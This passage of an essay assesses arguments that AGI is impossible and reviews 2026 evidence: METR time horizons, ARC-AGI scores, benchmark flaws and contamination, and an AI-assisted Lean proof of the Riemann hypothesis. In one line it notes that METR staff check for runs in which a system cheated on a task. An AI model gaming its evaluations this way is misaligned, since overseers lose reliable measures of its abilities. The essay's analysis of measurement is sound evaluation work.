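Some writers nevertheless argue that machines' performance must be limited because they lack understanding, without showing why one follows from the other. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, draws on the Chinese room to argue that AGI cannot emerge from current kinds of neural network at any scale, because they are incapable of "genuine understanding". Landgrebe and Smith, in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, likewise complain that language models "do not know anything". Even if they don't, a patient can still benefit from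 a model's correct diagnosis.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an essay arguing that current systems already show general intelligence, since people credit each other with it on much weaker evidence. That is a reasonable standard for performance, though Searle would have said that it doesn't settle whether the systems understand anything.

### Complex systems that nobody can model

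Landgrebe and Smith offer the most ambitious of the impossibility arguments. They set it out in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, with a second edition in 2025) and defended it in October 2026. In outline, and partly following Rapaport's reconstruction, it runs:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism.
2. The only way to engineer such intelligence is to model that system well enough to predict its behaviour.
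3. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So AGI is impossible.

In the technical sense used here, a complex system evolves, depends on its context, never settles into equilibrium and has no stable set of possible states. Simon (2023), reviewing the book, calls premise 3 the linchpin of the case. The premise's formal support comes from the concept of ergodicity.

Take some quantity X that varies randomly. A person can average it by following a single case for a very long time, or by looking at a great many cases together. The process is ergodic with respect to X if the two averages agree:

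lim(T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the long-run average along one path, and E[X] is the average across all cases. For example, a molecule in a sealed, undisturbed bottle of water eventually spends equal time in every part of the bottle, so following it for long enough would reveal as much as a snapshot of all the molecules. In a non-ergodic process, what happens along one path can depend on its starting point and history, so one average does not reliably predict the other.

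Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, which looks like growth of 5% a round. But over many rounds a typical player wins about half the time. One win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical multiplier per round is √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5% a round.

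Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few enormous fortunes account for the high average.

Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem in machine learning. Training searches for a model with low average error on a set of examples. Low error in training is a reliable sign of low error later only if the later cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Human life, they argue, keeps producing situations from new distributions, so a model that did well in training may not do well in them.

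The gamble is an awkward example for Landgrebe and Smith because it is non-ergodic yet very easy to model. A program that learned the two multipliers and the odds from past rounds could calculate the spread of future fortunes exactly. They accept that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, which in their view lack the recurrent patterns needed to model them. But their argument then depends on the lack of patterns, which non-ergodicity does not establish. Conversation, traffic and trade are full of recurrent patterns, though perhaps not enough to model them. Showing that a model is not guaranteed to work is also much weaker than showing that modelling is impossible.

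Rapaport finds the same gap in the book. Its evidence shows at most that no *known* mathematics fully models complex systems, but its conclusion requires that no mathematics ever could. The book offers no impossibility proof like Alan Turing's for the problem of predicting which programs halt, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists. Instead, it relies partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to argue that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come. Rapaport observes that physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have said the same about calculus.

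Premise 2 is even more doubtful, because a machine may not need to model a human to do human work. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how a system works inside, from simulation, which gets similar results by any means. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers. Human intelligence covers a range, and an AGI only has to fall somewhere within it. Clerk can do a client's taxes correctly without predicting what a particular accountant would have typed.

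*Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* finds a related ambiguity in the book's argument about copying brains. Emulating a brain could mean reproducing the general type or one individual brain, and each meaning makes one of the premises false.

Even without premise 2, Landgrebe and Smith could argue that a machine might fail however it worked inside, because the world outside the brain is complex too. For example, they think that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that only mathematical proof provides, and that complex systems rule this out. But human drivers do not have that kind of reliability either. Rapaport suggests comparing the number of serious accidents, which seems a much fairer test.

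People generally manage fairly well in the same non-ergodic world. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. Since they are also strict materialists, their view implies that at least one physical system copes with the world without a complete mathematical model of it. They think no artificial system could do so because engineers will never have the models they need. However, evolution produced the brain without a model of it, and AI developers already train systems whose inner workings they do not fully understand.

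Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests on constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with text sequences that were not in their training data. AI systems have recently proved open mathematical problems, which counts against this prediction because nobody had written those proofs before. But mathematics has strict rules, so Landgrebe and Smith could still expect machines to fail at something like running a hospital during an epidemic. Keeping a system reliable as conditions change is a serious engineering problem, but Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that it cannot be solved.

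### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought may be a form of computation, and that a thinking machine is therefore possible in principle. But they argue that building one by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time and data, and they offer a proof.

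The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a human might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. She is also guaranteed that a suitable program exists. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

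Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

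This is a very low bar. If 20 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 2% of the time, so a program that succeeded 3% of the time might be good enough.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the task is nevertheless intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. Faster growth can make a method impractical. For example, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a million when n is 20, but more than the number of atoms in the observable universe when n is 300. More precisely, they argue that the task is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

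They prove this by way of another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here a solver receives random strings of 0s and 1s, each with a yes/no label, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some small, efficient program predicts every label, or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. An earlier result by Shuichi Hirahara shows that it is intractable to tell which. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

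1. Give the method the labelled strings, as if they were situations and human behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh strings, repeat this many times and keep the best program.
3. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect"; otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, the method should find one that at least beats chance, and otherwise there is none to find. Dr. Ingenia's fast learning method would therefore give her a fast solution to an intractable problem, so the method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI is not inevitable in the foreseeable future. They say that any system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that fails to behave like a human in exponentially many situations.

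Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw is in step 1. D is initially the distribution of human behaviour, but in step 1 it becomes any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on Hirahara's strings. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn *every* such distribution, which computer scientists have more or less known since the 1980s. For instance, the functions that cryptographers use to scramble data are easy to compute but extremely hard to learn from examples.

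Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar. To show how much the proof leaves out, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics is unchanged, so the proof implies that learning to classify the photographs is intractable too, yet neural networks had learned to do it by 2012. The proof also implies that it is intractable to learn whether an image is brighter or darker than a medium grey.

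*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a tiny neural network with two hidden units and one output. The theorem shows that deciding whether any setting of the network's weights fits a given set of examples is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Engineers nonetheless train networks with billions of weights. The theorem concerns the worst possible examples, which engineers may never encounter, and they can usually accept an imperfect fit.

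Structure matters because every learning method has built-in biases towards some patterns. If all conceivable tasks counted equally, every method would do equally well on average. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses this result to argue that no learner is general in an absolute sense. That is correct, but it is also true of people. An AGI would need biases that suit the world people live in. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find the right ones, but sees no proof that doing so is impossible.

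Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any procedure, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for long procedures, and that learning becomes easier if the data include the steps they write down. No machine could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret, random key, but neither could another person, so this is hardly a failure to reach human level.

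Dr. Ingenia's perfect data make her problem easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with arbitrary distributions may make it far harder, so the result is not a safe lower bound on the difficulty of the actual task. Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Their theorem leaves open whether AGI is feasible.

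### Copying a mind and outperforming one

Even if they were sound, most of these arguments would not prevent machines from outperforming people.

| Argument | What it would rule out if sound | Would it prevent superhuman performance? |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem | A machine that captures everything an ideal mathematician can know | No, except perhaps in parts of mathematics |
| Embodiment | General intelligence without a body | Only in machines without bodies |
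| Chinese room | Understanding that comes from running a program alone | No |
| Brains too complex to model | A faithful copy of a human mind | No |
| A world too complex to model | Reliable action in open, changing settings | Yes, in those settings |
| Intractable learning | Learning to imitate people from examples | Not if machines can succeed in ways that people do not |

The last row depends on the difference between acting like a person and doing a job well. A chess program that makes moves no human would consider imitates human players poorly but still wins. Van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to whole abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. If they were right about that, the limit would affect performance as well as imitation.

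The argument from a complex world is the only one in the table that directly concerns how well a machine of any design could perform. But it would rule out reliable machines more clearly than powerful ones. Landgrebe and Smith regard missing a pun, or responding to a cry for help with a routine question, as typical machine failures, but Rapaport points out that a machine with both faults might still rule the world.

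## What tests of AI systems show

To measure what existing AI systems do, most researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring the results. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* explains that a system with a higher score is probably better, but the score doesn't show how much better, because one extra point may reflect a tiny improvement or a huge one.

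METR measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. The ARC-AGI tests measure how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar rules, while Dan Hendrycks and colleagues break human cognition into components and grade systems on each one.

### Time horizons

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure for METR, using a success rate of 50%.

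METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of tasks and tests AI systems on them. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI system gets the same instructions and six tries at each task, and a program scores the results. Staff also check for runs in which the system cheated.

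METR then fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The constant α reflects the system's overall ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β), the value of t that makes the right side zero.

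If β is 0.69, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. A system with a 50% horizon of eight hours then has odds of 2 to 1 on four-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is two hours. It would succeed on one in five 32-hour tasks.

An eight-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though people often take it to mean that a system can work alone for eight hours. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a system with an eight-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every eight-hour task. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

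The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
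| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

By May 2026 the tasks had become almost too easy for the models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks where a computer can check the answer. They estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year, compared with doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

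The faster pace has lasted longer than some people expected. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted a return to seven-month doublings by the end of the year. Cotra guessed in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. The November figure is close to her original guess, although the change of tasks makes the comparison inexact.

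### How far to trust the horizons

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty about human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

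METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that reasonable alternatives to the standard curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The standard curve has so few parameters that the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that getting better at very long tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes flatter.

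The same proportional increase in task length may not always require the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

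These results mostly concern technical work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with longer or shorter horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The human completion times come from people new to each project. Someone who already knew the code might finish an eight-hour task much sooner, so a system with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a day of that person's work.

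### Learning new rules

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests around his view that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills. In ARC-AGI-1, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

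ARC Prize, which runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all the games. A player's score depends on how many actions they need to complete a level, compared with the median for people who completed it.

AI models did terribly at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, as ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, reported. These scores from ARC Prize's *Results* show how quickly that changed:

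| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

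A high score on one kind of test can reflect a narrow ability. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, does well on the grid puzzles, whose format has been public for years, but fails almost completely at the games.

The near-perfect scores also depend on the test set-up. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that used OpenAI's own tools to keep its hidden reasoning and compress long histories.

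According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects software built specially for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use. That is a sensible rule, and the 99.9% score counts under it, though it cost about $19,000 to obtain. ARC Prize paid people less than $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

With OpenAI's tools, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games are small and predictable, and each has a fixed goal.

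### Grading the components of cognition

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision and several kinds of memory. The list is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on many mental tests correlate. Each ability counts for 10%, so a system that matched a well-educated adult in all ten would score 100%.

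GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. These scores predate all the results in the ARC-AGI table above, so they probably understate what current models can do, particularly in reasoning.

The separate scores for the ten abilities are more informative than the total. A system could score 90% with no lasting memory, and a person like that would struggle to hold down most jobs. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, since nothing in the psychology implies that speed matters exactly as much as knowledge. None of the ten abilities is physical skill, so a machine with a perfect score might still be unable to fix a pipe.

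### Fast progress where answers are easy to check

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures: Epoch's general index of capabilities, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The best explanation was a break between older models and "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as older ones.

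Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of data on older models for this test, so it might have missed a change.

The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies train the models using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This is much easier to do with code, which either runs or doesn't, than with a task like choosing a research topic, where success may take years to become clear.

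METR has tried to test judgement directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while those of a year earlier were clearly below it. So judgement seems to be improving too, though it is hard to tell how fast from so few tasks.

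### Faulty, leaked and unrealistic tests

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. Landgrebe and Smith describe the audit that led to this decision. OpenAI's staff examined 138 problems and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected solutions that worked.

This figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI chose because a strong model had not solved them consistently, so flawed problems were likely to be more common among them than in the rest of the benchmark. If the other 362 problems were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed, though people sometimes cite the figure as if most of it were. Tests that reject correct answers also make models look worse than they are.

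Contamination has the opposite effect. It happens when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data, so the model can reproduce a solution without being able to work it out. OpenAI found that models from several companies could reproduce some SWE-bench solutions from memory. When SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code, was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder, which accounts for part of the gap.

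Landgrebe and Smith give other reasons to be suspicious of test results. When researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess what it was, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. AI models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous replies, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see these as cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

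*How to game the METR plot* notes that descriptions of many METR tasks are public, so a company could train its models on similar work. About 15% of the tasks themselves are also public. Leaving these out makes little difference to the time horizons of most models, but it cuts that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%.

Contamination can inflate a particular score, but it is not a plausible explanation of the overall trend, because scores have also risen on new or unpublished material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did substantially better than its predecessor on software vulnerabilities from the three months before the test. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose on games that ARC Prize does not publish. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude could not have memorised because nobody had proved it before.

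The tests' lack of realism is a more serious problem. Well-specified tasks with automatic marking are unlike most jobs, in which people have to work out what a client wants, deal with colleagues and produce something that others can build on. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or did not follow the project's conventions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from Epoch AI and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

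Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, he calculates that the trend implies horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But he uses horizons that others extrapolated from a different index rather than METR's measurements, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. OpenAI says its models do less well on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which at least supports the direction of Naam's argument.

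### Whether current methods are enough

Companies build today's leading systems by training a large neural network on text and other data, then improving it with reinforcement learning. Critics think this approach cannot produce certain abilities, and the tests are more relevant to some of these abilities than to others.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the main problem is that language models don't learn on the job. Employees improve with practice, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage supports his view. Astra learned the rules of new games as it played, but its score dropped by more than a third when it had to rely on its own notes. None of the tests here measures whether a model does better work because of its experience a month earlier, which seems a large omission.

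Chollet worries that models need far too many examples to learn. ARC-AGI-3 tests this most directly, and the best models now learn its games in fewer actions than people do. But the count of actions leaves out what a model learned in training, and a person who had played thousands of similar games would also need few actions. The result shows that models can quickly learn the rules of a small, closed world, though they may still be inefficient at learning a trade.

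Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a system needs an internal model of how that world behaves. Astra built compact models of its games that tracked the objects, the rules and the likely effects of each move, so language models can evidently build some kind of world model. But those games take place on a grid on a screen, which is a very simple world. METR's tasks, the ARC-AGI games and Hendrycks's components don't involve robots, so they provide almost no evidence about physical skill.

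The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long complained that neural networks are unreliable, and time horizons partly support him. On the imaginary curve with an eight-hour horizon, the system would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. METR expects reliability to follow a similar upward trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If so, unreliability would delay but not prevent the automation of jobs like air traffic control.

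Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the current approach. Epoch's results suggest that the speed-up came with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, not just with bigger models trained on more text. Critics who said that size alone would not be enough can therefore claim to have been right, but this is a poor reason to expect AGI to be far away, because companies made the change within a few years and kept the same basic kind of network. It matters more whether companies can find a training signal for work that cannot be marked automatically. The improvement on METR's judgement tasks is a small sign that they can, while Hong's results suggest that they had not found one by late 2026.

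### The claim that AGI is already here

In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that human-level AI already exists. They point out that general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either. They add that it need not resemble human intelligence internally. In a 2025 experiment they cite, judges who chatted by text with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time.

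That experiment used five-minute conversations, so it was much easier than the two-hour test in the Metaculus definition. Still, the broader argument is persuasive. If a person could write competent code, discuss tax law and translate poetry, most people would call them generally intelligent even if they had a poor memory.

Marcus and other critics reply that a system can answer many questions correctly without the flexible competence that such answers would indicate in a person. A student who explains a theorem well can usually apply it to an unfamiliar problem, but a model may explain it well because it has seen thousands of explanations. This argument was strong when applied to early language models, which often failed when someone changed the wording of a puzzle, but it is weaker for systems that learn new games faster than most people.

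Definitions that concern whole jobs are more useful to compare current systems with. LEAP's definition requires a system to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Models that fall short of an ordinary employee at Epoch AI don't meet that standard. METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate even AI research, where the models are strongest, though it expressed some uncertainty.

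## What AI has done in research and in the economy

Most tests of AI systems use problems with known answers. In 2026 AI systems also solved previously unsolved problems, and enough people used AI at work for economists to look for effects on output.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is

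ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to all complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis states that all of those other points have real part ½. This matters because the zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and if the hypothesis is true, the best simple formula for counting them is off by at most a few trillion.

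On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's letter about their collaboration. Alpöge writes that he chose the approach, which was to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a setting where the same combination might work for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

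His example concerns an older argument by Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for systems in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument needs functions that vanish many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof instead uses a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed the length of the chain, √X steps for a sum over the primes up to X. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and he says there were tens of such moments.

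The timeline in the letter runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result by its own model, to 16 November. The proof therefore took about six weeks, and it seems to have built partly on the work of OpenAI's model. Claude had failed to resolve the same hypothesis in August. According to Anthropic, it produced only a lesser result as a by-product and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

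Instead of publishing an ordinary paper, Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines long. Alpöge also said that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and several commentators repeated the figure. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this was a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages.

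Nobody could read that much in a day, but computers could check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release, on four grounds:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
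- The code proves that statement, not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared the two and found that they match.
- The proof is valid according to several checkers, which different people wrote in different programming languages. Two of these come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 parts of the code compile and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. He says he ran these checks with Claude's help (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), but the checkers are ordinary programs that anyone can run without Claude.

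### A warning sign that people named in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, called the Riemann hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that people had picked out this problem beforehand, so it is less likely than other famous problems AI has solved to have just happened to suit machines. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI good at anything that people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a large stock of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade but suggests that the company could reach that level.

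A sign of general intelligence is better evidence if people choose it in advance, but they can still choose a bad one. Sutherland said in 2024 that if an AI ever proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems", as Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* For decades many people thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess at the highest level, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess.

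Gary Marcus draws this comparison in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026). The comparison is only partly fair, because Claude models also write software and learn unfamiliar games. Still, being good at proofs and programs might not make a model good at much else. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) imagines a world in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

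Some people suggested that the Riemann hypothesis had turned out to be easier than expected. Nate Soares, another prominent commentator on AI risk, conceded this but replied that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might be easier than expected too. His reply is a good one if the two kinds of work are similar enough, but they differ importantly in the speed of feedback. An independent checker took 28 minutes to check the whole Riemann proof, while a full test of a new way to train large models can take months.

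### Human guidance and human understanding

Marcus's main objection is that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work throughout, so AI did not prove the hypothesis alone. Marcus argues that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the mathematician. The facts seem to support him, since Claude had failed in August and Alpöge says he set the direction himself.

But Marcus's argument depends on an odd standard for AGI. No person had published a complete proof in 167 years either, though Alessandro Maria Masullo has a draft of more than 900 pages, written without AI, that he says still has problems. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a machine as capable as a well-educated adult, and such a machine would need a lot of help with the Riemann hypothesis. So Claude's need for guidance doesn't show that it falls short of AGI. Its contribution doesn't show that it qualifies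 either, because a system could do brilliant number theory and still be unable to run a payroll department.

Marcus's point about the tools is stronger. The proof depended on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people wrote over many years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable, and a computer cannot check a diagnosis the way it checks a proof. Progress on the benchmarks has likewise been fastest on work that a machine can mark.

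In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object to calling Alpöge's file a proof at all. They argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Mathematicians have traditionally valued proofs because readers can follow the reasoning themselves instead of taking someone's word for the result. A reader of 17 million lines of Lean has to trust the checking programs.

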